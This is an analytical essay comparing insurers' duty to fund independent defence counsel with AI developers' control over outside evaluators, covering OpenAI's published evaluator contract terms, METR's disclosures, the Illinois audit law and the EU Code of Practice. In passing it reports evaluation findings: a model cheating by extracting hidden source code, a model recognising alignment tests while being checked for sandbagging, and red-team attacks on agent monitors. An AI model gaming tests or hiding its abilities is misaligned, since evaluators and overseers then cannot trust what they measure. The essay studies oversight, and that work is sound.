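Settlements involve larger sums and a harder choice. Justice Brown's majority opinion in *Blue Ridge Ins. Co. v. Jacobsen* (2001) concerned a dog attack. Brigitte Jacobsen, a former kennel owner, had helped another breeder, E'dee Bolognesi, buy a Rottweiler from Germany. About five months later, the dog mauled Bolognesi, who suffered 17 fractures to one arm and needed 17 operations. She and her husband sued the Jacobsens. Blue Ridge, the Jacobsens' home insurer, doubted that their policy covered an injury connected with the dog business,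 so it reserved its rights and provided independent counsel.

The Bolognesis offered to settle for $300,000, the policy limit. Under an earlier decision, an insurer that rejects a reasonable offer within the limit risks having to pay the whole judgment, however large, and it may not consider its doubts about coverage when judging whether the offer is reasonable. Blue Ridge wanted to accept and seek repayment from the Jacobsens later. The Jacobsens would not agree to repay, take over their own defence, or promise not to sue Blue Ridge if it rejected the offer. Blue Ridge settled over their objection.

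The court held that an insurer can recover a reasonable settlement of claims outside the policy if it has met three conditions:

- It reserved its rights expressly and in good time.
- It told the insureds that it intended to accept the offer.
- It offered to let them take over their own defence if they disagreed.

Brown reasoned that otherwise the Jacobsens could turn an uncovered claim into a covered one just by objecting. The Ninth Circuit then affirmed the order requiring the Jacobsens to reimburse Blue Ridge for the full $300,000.

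The offer to let insureds defend themselves may do little for people who bought insurance because they could not afford a lawyer. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result, proposed letting insureds refuse the settlement and keep the insurer's defence if they gave up the right to sue the insurer over the refusal. Blue Ridge had offered the Jacobsens this choice. An insurer that wins may still recover little. The Jacobsens said they did not have $300,000, and the court acknowledged that insurers often bear the risk that an insured cannot repay.

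### Suing the independent lawyer

An insurer that thinks the lawyer padded the bill may be able to sue the lawyer rather than the client. The California Supreme Court allowed an insurer to sue the lawyer directly in *Hartford Casualty Ins. Co. v. J.R. Marketing, L.L.C.* (2015), but the circumstances were unusual.

J.R. Marketing and others faced a business lawsuit in Marin County in 2005. Hartford first refused to defend them. After they sued Hartford, it agreed to defend them under a reservation of rights, but would not pay the earlier costs or provide independent counsel. In 2006, a trial court ordered it to do both. The insureds chose the law firm Squire Sanders. When Hartford still failed to pay the firm's bills on time, the court ordered it to pay future bills within 30 days and barred it from using the rate cap. The order, which Squire Sanders had drafted, required the bills to be reasonable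 and necessary and let Hartford seek reimbursement for excessive charges once the Marin County case was over.

By the time that case ended in 2009, Hartford had paid about $15 million in defence costs, including $13.5 million to Squire Sanders. It sued to recover much of this, alleging among other things that the firm had overcharged. The lower courts held that Hartford could seek repayment only from its insureds, who might then pursue their lawyers.

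The Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that if the charges were excessive and did nothing for the clients, the lawyers were the ones who had profited. The insureds had paid premiums to avoid legal expenses, so it made little sense to put them through another lawsuit over their lawyers' bills.

Squire Sanders objected that lawyers cannot be independent if they fear a lawsuit from the insurer. The court pointed out that lawyers already justify their fees to outsiders in bankruptcies and class actions, and that section 2860 itself provides for fee disputes. It also set a standard that favours the lawyer, under which the insurer must prove that the charges were unreasonable given what the lawyer knew when incurring them, not just that a tactic later failed.

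The California Supreme Court did not decide whether Squire Sanders had overcharged anyone. Its ruling relied heavily on the 2006 order, which gave Hartford the right to seek reimbursement from someone. The court left open whether an insurer that has broken its duty to defend could seek reimbursement without such an order, and whether fee disputes in general should wait until the lawsuit is over.

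Justice Liu agreed with the result but was more worried than the majority about the lawyer's independence. Hartford had lost its usual right to follow and take part in the defence, so a later fee claim was more threatening than in an ordinary case. Liu wanted courts to presume that the work had mainly benefited the client. Taking seven depositions instead of three, for instance, might be padding or thoroughness. The majority did not adopt this presumption, so a careful lawyer has some reason to record why each expensive step seemed necessary.

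### What an insurer loses by refusing to defend

An insurer that wrongly refuses to defend generally owes the insured's reasonable legal fees, without the cap. In the *City Art* case, Travelers tried to apply the cap to work done before it began paying for the defence. Mondaq's *Carrier Cannot Rely on California Statute to Limit Attorney Rates Retroactively* quotes the Court of Appeal, which called the idea "nonsensical" because it would let an insurer that had refused to defend reduce what it owed by proving that it had also failed to provide independent counsel.

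Paying late or too little can have the same effect. In 2015, a federal court in California found that Travelers had breached its duty by not providing Centex Homes with a timely defence. The law firm Blank Rome cites the case for the rule that an insurer loses both control of the defence and the rate cap after even a short delay. Farella Braun + Martel's *Insurer's Agreement to Defend Insufficient* describes another federal case, in which two insurers could not use section 2860 against Seagate. One of them had agreed to defend but had not paid enough.

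It is less clear whether an insurer can regain the cap by starting to pay properly. *City Art* suggests that it can, for work done from then on. But the order against Hartford removed the cap from future bills too, which suggests that it cannot. The Supreme Court took that order as given without ruling on whether it was right.

The insurer may also have to wait for arbitration. An arbitrator ordinarily decides the fee amount even if the insured has raised other issues in court, according to a 2008 decision quoted in Troutman Pepper's *California Courts Continue To Narrowly Interpret California Civil Code § 2860*. But in *Intergulf Development LLC v. Superior Court* (2010), a developer alleged that its insurer had failed to defend it at all, and the insurer asked to arbitrate the fees. The Court of Appeal held that a court must first decide whether the insurer had breached its duty to defend.

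The law firm Allen Matkins reads *Intergulf* as denying an insurer in breach both the cap and arbitration. That reading probably goes too far, because the court left the insurer free to seek remedies under section 2860 later, as Insurance Journal's *Insurers* (2010) reported. A 2011 decision, quoted in Gordon Rees' *Janopaul Block Companies LLC v. Superior Court*, confirmed that a dispute over the amount of independent counsel's fees must ultimately go to arbitration. An insurer accused of abandoning its customer therefore cannot force arbitration before a court decides that accusation, but it may still end up arbitrating the bill.

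An insurer that wrongly refuses to defend can owe well more than legal fees. As *Gray* showed, it may have to pay the judgment against the insured. In a 2014 case, the California Court of Appeal held that an insurer that refuses in bad faith may also owe the cost of a settlement the insured negotiated alone. According to Chambers' *Insurance & Reinsurance 2026*, a 2025 decision held that an honest disagreement about coverage does not excuse a refusal.

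### Paying first and arguing later

The most valuable part of the arrangement for the insured is that the insurer must fund the defence while the lawsuit is going on. The insurer cannot stop paying just because it dislikes the lawyer's strategy or expects to win the coverage dispute. Crowell & Moring's *California Court Upholds Insurer's Duty to Defend After Covered Claim Is Dismissed* describes a recent case in which the insurer had to keep paying even after the court dismissed the only claim that had formally brought the lawsuit within the policy.

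Policyholders complain that the capped rate leaves this defence underfunded. Haskett and colleagues note that legal costs often do not count towards the policy limit, so insurers save money by keeping rates low across thousands of cases, even if a cheaper lawyer does worse in a few difficult ones. A wealthy company can pay the difference, but an insured without much money may have to choose among lawyers who will accept the insurer's rate, many of whom already work for insurers.

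Insurers complain that they pay for work they do not control. Hartford had to fund Squire Sanders throughout the Marin County case, and nine years after the order to pay, Hartford was still litigating over whom it could sue. Stern, in the Duane Morris article, argues that insureds lose money too, because the insurer's regular lawyers are often more experienced in the subject and better at controlling costs. He also notes that a lawyer who advises a client to demand independent counsel may be hoping for the job.

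Stern's advice makes sense for a client whose coverage does not depend on how the lawyer runs the case. When it does, as with the party host, the extra $75,000 might be worth paying to avoid a finding that leaves him without coverage. But he has to raise the money during the lawsuit, before he knows whether he needed the protection.

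## What AI developers reserve when they engage outside evaluators

An insurer reserves its rights by notifying the insured, but when a developer brings in an evaluator, nobody notifies those who rely on the evaluation. The developer may still reserve powers to block, dispute, narrow or end the evaluation later. Some of these powers are in contracts that the public mostly cannot read, and others come from the developer's control over the model. Finding them requires combining the few published contract terms with evaluators' disclosures and the history of past evaluations.

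### The contract terms OpenAI has published

The best source is the appendix to OpenAI's 2025 post on external testing, which quotes three passages from its agreements with evaluators. OpenAI calls them illustrative, so different evaluators may have signed different terms. Two passages use the term "Supplier" for the evaluator and read like parts of one services contract. The third uses "Researcher" and has more generous terms.

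Under the supplier wording, the evaluator "retains" the right to use its results for research and publication, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. The appendix leaves out the clause on ownership, but a company can only license back something it owns, so the results seem to belong to OpenAI in at least some agreements. The evaluator may not use them commercially or disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. It must also submit anything it wants to publish for OpenAI's written approval.

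Nearly everything an evaluator might want to publish counts as confidential. The definition covers any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, along with the model's outputs and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using it. The second passage adds all the evaluator's results and the terms of the agreement. The usual exceptions apply, such as information that was already public or that the evaluator already had.

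Suppose an evaluator tests two versions of a new OpenAI model before release, the customer version and one without safeguards. The version without safeguards breaks into computer networks, while the customer version refuses to try. The customer version stops counting as a non-public model once OpenAI releases it. OpenAI will probably never release the version without safeguards, so the more alarming result stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to let the evaluator publish it.

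Under the researcher wording, an evaluator can publish noncommercial work without approval if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Confidentiality also ends after two years, except for trade secrets. METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol less than eleven months later, so a finding published after a two-year wait would be mostly of historical interest.

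| Source of the finding | Supplier wording | Researcher wording |
|---|---|---|
| A version OpenAI has released | Needs written approval | Free to publish noncommercially |
| A version OpenAI has not released | Needs written approval, and permission to disclose confidential information | Needs written approval |
| Any version, after two years | No time limit in the published passages | Free to publish, except trade secrets |

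The supplier wording makes the agreement itself confidential, so an evaluator may be unable to tell readers what powers the developer has. Something similar happened with FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems built by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said its contract kept it from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch later said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

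An evaluator may also want to warn a regulator. The researcher wording allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, if the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the published passages allows a voluntary warning, though whistleblower laws may sometimes override a contract.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and to check the facts. Both are good reasons, because a detailed account of a safeguard can help somebody get around it, and an evaluator can misunderstand how a test system was set up. A developer that could not keep anything secret would also share less with evaluators. Evaluators do some of the work of protecting confidential information themselves. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which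 developer's unreleased model they are testing.

But OpenAI would need a much narrower right than the supplier wording gives it to correct errors and remove secrets. The wording puts no limit on its grounds for refusing approval, so OpenAI could refuse because a conclusion is embarrassing. OpenAI says it does not use its power this way, and the evaluators' own accounts support this so far.

### What METR discloses about its work with OpenAI

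METR's reports on OpenAI models begin with a note on independence. The notes for its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol are almost identical. In both, METR says that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report.

According to a footnote, METR had an "informal understanding" that OpenAI would check for confidential information rather than approve conclusions about safety. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the review, and that it can freely publish anything that depends only on public information. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

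This unusually candid disclosure shows how far the contract and the practice can differ. METR can vouch for what OpenAI did, but the relying parties also need to know what OpenAI could have done if the results had been worse. An informal understanding is most likely to fail when the results are bad, because the developer then has the most to lose from publication.

For GPT-5, the public also knows roughly what the review removed. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong:

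- details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI

Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review is reasonable for a public report that was never meant as formal oversight.

An evaluator cannot see how a developer trained a model, so METR uses its checklist to ask. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that no direct training pressure had encouraged the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR published a summary of these answers, which it believes is accurate, but readers cannot compare it with the original wording. METR did not independently verify the answers and assumed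 for the assessment that they were true, so even a careful evaluation could reach the wrong conclusion if one of them was wrong.

METR defends these terms partly by saying that the work is experimental. It wants to learn how outside evaluation can work without the "additional friction" of a formal oversight relationship. That was a sensible way to begin, but the defense becomes less convincing as developers cite such evaluations more often and outsiders start to treat them as oversight, which METR says they are not.

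### What is known about other developers

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have published contract terms comparable to OpenAI's. Most of the public information again comes from METR. For its early 2026 pilot with those three companies and OpenAI, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used publicly, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposted METR's announcement. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), describes negotiating the agreements.

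METR says in the public version of its report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether the missing material matters without seeing it.

Anthropic has let METR compare the public and private versions of its documents. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined the risk that Anthropic's models might undermine the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on a later model, includes a section on what Anthropic withheld from the public. Seeing both versions lets an outsider judge whether a developer is hiding something important or just protecting a trade secret.

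METR went further in its 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, where it considered five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions.

METR published a finding that a section of Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the report. This is probably the best public evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer that controls its access. But METR was criticising an argument that Anthropic had already decided to publish, and a finding that an unreleased model was dangerous would be a much harder test of the relationship.

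### Fees, free tokens and future access

OpenAI promises in its post that payment never depends on results, but the contract passages it published do not include a fee clause. The promise rules out paying an evaluator more for a favourable report. It does not cover whether an evaluator that publishes an unfavourable report will get another contract. The trial court in *Cumis* had a similar worry about lawyers who depended on an insurer for future cases.

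METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations. Its funding comes mostly from donations, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain in the relevant report.

METR does accept access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens", which let it run the models without paying for the computing. If a developer withdrew them, METR would lose something it uses every day for its evaluations and its own research and engineering.

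Apollo Research does not appear to have published its fee terms for evaluating OpenAI's models, so readers of its evaluations cannot tell what it was paid, if anything, or on what conditions. METR's disclosures cover fees but not the value of the free tokens it received.

Even an evaluator that takes no money needs the developer's permission for some tests. METR lists 15 evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR can test a closed model independently after its release, but it needs the developer's help to test one before release or with its safeguards removed.

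*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. It distinguishes the power to design an evaluation from control over the computing, data, funding and model access the evaluation needs. Evaluators who had the power to design evaluations but didn't control these resources never achieved more than partial independence. The framework treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but a provider's free credits as only partly under it, because the provider can withdraw them.

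Adan and colleagues have not yet applied the framework to evaluators in rich countries. If it were applied to METR, donations would be a more secure form of support than tokens, and access before release would be the least secure. They also cite earlier work arguing that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure face pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. This pressure can exist without any threat from the developer, and it is hard to observe because an evaluator might respond just by choosing a safer topic.

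*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that performed it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 by outsiders. The same few organisations kept appearing across developers, and in some cases the developers helped to fund them. Other money came from a small group of foundations, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

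The mapping can only include what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some payments. It also starts from system cards, which developers write, so it can miss work they chose not to cite. It gives a short multiple-choice test the same weight as a month of expert work. The 68% figure shows that developers still do most of the testing they report, but not how much influence they have over the rest.

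### Choosing the timing and depth

A developer can shape an evaluation before anyone writes a report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that developers engage outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This describes its member companies' practice and leaves them to judge the timing and depth. Their safety policies can also leave decisions about outside testing to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which says the company works with outsiders to test safeguards "if we deem" that a release warrants it and good testing is available. The assessment gave the policy 25% for having outsiders replicate the company's evaluations.

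The depth of review a developer chooses also affects which mistakes an evaluator can find. An evaluator who only reads about the developer's methods might notice that a biology test measures textbook knowledge instead of practical skill. But, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, this kind of review cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs. The forum recommends giving evaluators only the minimum information necessary, to protect model weights and training data. That is reasonable for security, but it lets the developer decide what is necessary.

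Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5.5 shows how much can depend on whether a developer lets evaluators read a model's reasoning. Apollo told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release, and then checked whether it would fail on purpose. The model kept answering correctly. However, Apollo could also read its reasoning, and in 52% of the samples found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test. Without that access, Apollo would have had only the reassuring result that the model kept answering correctly. OpenAI itself used this example in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

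Timing can narrow an evaluation without anyone intending it. In November 2025, METR had about two weeks to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received one checkpoint on 4 November and a second on 7 November, and OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second was final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR says that its report's main results date from after the warning, so it did repeat the work, but it had only two days before it sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November.

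METR had examined whether GPT-5 might sabotage work inside an AI company, but it did not fully repeat this assessment for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had found the scope hard to define and thought a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer. The access METR had was poorly suited to the question, though nobody ordered it to drop the topic.

There appears to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which a developer used its contract to block an evaluator's conclusion or ended an evaluation early. This is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if the contracts were public, because an evaluator whose conclusion had been blocked might not be free to say so. The milder cases also suggest that a developer seldom needs a formal veto, since a late checkpoint, a short deadline or a missing log can limit what an evaluator can conclude.

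### Disputing how an evaluator tested the model

A developer can also contest a result, often for good reasons, by disputing how the evaluator elicited the model's capabilities. A model working through a long task needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. The same model can succeed with one harness and fail with another. OpenAI's playbook calls avoidable weak elicitation "a measurement failure", because the score is then a poor measure of what the model can do.

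Scores also depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. In one set of hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, allowing ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends describing a score as a lower bound when performance is still rising. This advice would generally make models look more dangerous, so it seems unlikely to be an attempt to secure favourable results.

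But the playbook also gives a developer grounds to dispute an alarming result. The evaluator may have given a simulated attacker an unrealistically large budget, or credited the model for exploiting a flaw in the test. OpenAI recommends that evaluators check for such shortcuts and for questions the model saw in training, among other problems. These problems are all real, but a developer has less reason to look for them when it likes the result.

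METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one of these choices can affect a result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. If it had published only one, OpenAI or a critic could have objected to the choice with equal justification.

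OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding tool, because it wants tests to cover the kind of system that customers use. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though, METR's preliminary estimate with the Codex harness was under an hour, compared with about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's own harness. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differed. OpenAI calls Codex a floor, and evaluators can add a stronger harness, so the request should not lower the final estimate unless they run out of time to use both.

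The playbook is advice, and the published contract passages do not give OpenAI a right to dictate methods. An evaluator can disagree and explain why. But OpenAI's advice on methods carries more weight than a competitor's would, because OpenAI writes the system card, reviews the evaluator's report before publication and decides whom to invite next time.

### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to set minimum terms of their own. In December 2025 a group of them launched the AI Evaluator Forum and released a standard, AEF-1, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce's event page lists launch speakers from METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio, among others. METR says it contributed to the standard.

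Adan and colleagues summarise its main conditions:

- **Access:** the evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
- **Resources:** it has enough time for a thorough assessment and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.
- **Analytic autonomy:** it decides the scope and methods of the evaluation and how to present the results.
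- **Transparency:** it discloses its methods.

The standard also covers results-based payment and when an evaluator should recuse itself, according to Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*.

OpenAI's supplier wording fits these conditions badly in one respect, because an evaluator does not fully control how its results are presented if the developer must approve them in writing. METR's account suggests that METR had this control in practice when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but only because OpenAI chose not to interfere. The timetable for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR evaluated shortly before the standard appeared, also raises doubt about whether two days is enough to repeat an evaluation thoroughly.

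AEF-1 gives evaluators something to cite when they negotiate and a reason to refuse bad terms together. A developer that dislikes it can still look for an evaluator with lower standards or do the testing itself. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to do the work. It does not oblige a developer to give anyone access.

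## Whether the developer owes an evaluation, and to whom

The Cumis rule changes who conducts a defence that the insurer already owes. The duty to defend comes from the policy, and section 2860 applies only where a policy imposes that duty. If the party host had never bought liability insurance, he could not have made any insurer pay for his lawyer, even if he badly needed one.

A developer may not owe anyone an outside evaluation. If a contract made it pay for an evaluator it did not choose, it could avoid the expense by cancelling the evaluation. An insurer cannot avoid paying for a defence as easily, because one that wrongly refuses to defend may also have to pay the judgment, as Zurich did in *Gray*. A clause modelled on *Cumis* therefore works only if the developer cannot cancel the evaluation, and few such evaluations exist.

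### The Illinois audit

The clearest American duty to obtain an evaluation comes from Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only US AI law that requires third-party audits. The Act takes effect in January 2027. Audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. To qualify, a company must train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

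Under the Act, the developer selects the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not deal with repeat business, so a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year.

The auditor reviews the company's compliance and internal controls, which is different from testing a model. Suppose a developer's published safety framework commits it to checking each new model with a multiple-choice biology test. The auditor must report whether the developer kept to its framework, and can recommend better ways to ensure compliance. But the Act does not require anyone outside the company to run a harder test. The developer must describe its approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model.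 It could apparently satisfy both requirements by saying that it used none.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The developer can look up the maximum penalty in advance, unlike an insurer that refuses to defend, which cannot know what the refusal will cost.

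The Act might also change before the first audit. President Trump issued an executive order directing the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. However, the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026 that the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state. If the federal government adopts equivalent rules, including audits, Illinois can let developers follow those instead. According to DLA Piper, a draft bill by two members of Congress would have the government license the auditing organisations, but developers would still hire them.

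California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require an outside audit. Illinois's law closely follows both but adds an audit requirement, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the California and New York duties as covering transparency, safety and reporting. New York's legislature originally passed a similar audit requirement, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

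### Outside testing under European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require an outsider to do it. The commitment to outside evaluation comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they assumed its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

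Besides running their own tests, developers that sign the Code must ensure that qualified, independent outsiders test their models for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They must give these evaluators enough access, information, computing power and time. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. METR had about two weeks to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Developers may not store or analyse what happens in an evaluator's test runs without permission.

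The Code allows two exceptions:

- **The model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer.** The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment. The new one must score no higher on relevant quick tests, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and the developer must have no other reason to expect materially greater danger.
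- **The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the missing evidence into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model might qualify for the first exception, but a new flagship usually should not, because it would score higher. The second exception is easier to abuse because the developer runs the search and writes the terms. It could offer terms that good evaluators refuse and then report that it found nobody. The European Commission could object, but it would have to investigate why nobody applied.

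The Code's definition of independence is stricter than the one in Illinois. The evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. A fee of €100,000 probably does not make a large evaluator financially dependent, but it might if the fee were half of the evaluator's income. METR accepts no fees from developers, but its daily use of their free tokens might count as operational dependence on a strict reading. It is also unclear whether a developer that can block publication, as OpenAI can under some of its contracts, controls an evaluator's conclusions or only who can read them.

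The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92 of the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation covers the access developers must provide and how the Commission selects its experts.

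An earlier draft of the implementing regulation gave the Commission access to model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Uuk (2026) welcomed this in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation*. The Commission could also make a developer switch off logs that would track the evaluation. But Uuk thought the draft's test of experts' independence was too weak. The test covered contracts with developers over the previous 12 months but omitted research funding and computing access, and the Commission only had to take its criteria into account.

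Article 92 goes further than the Cumis rule in one respect, because the developer can neither choose the evaluator nor end the evaluation. But the Commission decides whether to conduct an evaluation at all, whereas an insured whose insurer owes him a defence does not depend on an official's decision to get one.

### What developers have promised

Developers' safety frameworks mention outside evaluation in cautious terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes several, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". The developer decides what is appropriate or feasible, so it is hard to say what would break such a promise.

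The promises of employee-like access are more specific. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, but a unilateral commitment is generally hard to enforce as a contract because nobody has given anything in return for it.

Voluntary evaluations can still be useful. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. But Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved. A contract might have guaranteed that access, but it would not have protected an evaluation that OpenAI had not agreed to hold.

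Some of these promises are already enforceable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observed that new laws increasingly treat the companies' frameworks as a way to hold them accountable. Since January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. From 2028, the same failure will carry as heavy a penalty as a skipped audit under the Illinois Act. If a framework says that an outside evaluator will test every major model before release, an Attorney General could sue over a missing test. The risk of a lawsuit may also encourage developers to keep the wording vague. A developer can also remove the promise, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

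| Source | Duty | Payer | Selector | Right to withdraw | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Developer | Developer | None, unless an equivalent federal rule replaces it | Illinois Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside tests for each systemic risk | Not specified, but the developer must supply resources | Developer | Two exceptions, and signing is voluntary | European Commission, through the AI Act |
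| AI Act, Article 92 | Give access to the Commission or its experts | Developer supplies access | Commission | None for the developer | European Commission |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No outside audit | None | None | Does not apply | None for an audit |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Outside evaluation where the developer thinks it appropriate | Usually the developer | Developer | Developer can amend the framework | California Attorney General since 2026, and Illinois Attorney General from 2028 |
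| Chief executives' promises | Employee-like access for evaluators | Depends on the agreement | Developer | Developer can change its mind, subject to any contract | Nobody, unless a contract or framework includes the promise |

The Code's tests are the best match for an insurer's duty to defend because they concern the model itself, the developer arranges them, and a developer that has signed the Code needs a recognised reason to skip them. The Illinois audit is harder to avoid but covers less of what an evaluator does.

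### Who could stand where the insured stands

Even when the law requires an evaluation, the developer may not owe it to anyone in the way an insurer owes a legal defence to the insured. The insured has paid for protection under a contract, and once he qualifies for independent counsel, he can choose a lawyer and sue if the insurer does not pay. None of the people who rely on an AI evaluation has all of these rights.

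The public has the most to lose from a missed danger and the weakest legal position. Most people have no contract with a developer, and those who subscribe to a chatbot have paid to use it, not to have it tested. Members of the public cannot choose the evaluator. The Illinois Act lets them report a serious incident but gives them no right to sue over a missing audit, and any penalty goes into a state fund. Someone injured by a model may have a claim under other laws, but that claim would be for the injury, when it is too late for an evaluation to prevent it.

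A regulator can act on the public's behalf. The Illinois Attorney General can sue a developer that skips its audit, and the European Commission can choose experts and start proceedings that may lead to a fine. Illinois also charges large developers to cover the cost of administering the Act, so that funding does not depend on each company's goodwill.

But regulators have legal powers, while an insured has rights it bought with its policy. The European Commission does not need a Cumis rule to get an independent evaluator, because it can appoint one. Illinois has more use for such a rule, since its Attorney General cannot choose the auditor and ordinarily receives the report with the developer's redactions. Letting the state choose the auditor would make it something like a guardian who picks a lawyer for a child, but this would require a change in the law, which the parties to an evaluation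 agreement cannot make.

A business customer comes closest to the insured because it has a contract with the developer and pays it. Suppose a hospital group pays $4 million a year for a model that helps doctors choose drug doses. The developer promises an outside evaluation of every major upgrade but keeps the right to approve the report. If the developer then suppresses a report about dangerous doses, the hospital group can point to a specific promise it paid for. If the contract also let the hospital group appoint another evaluator at the developer's expense, it would be in nearly the same position as the insured.

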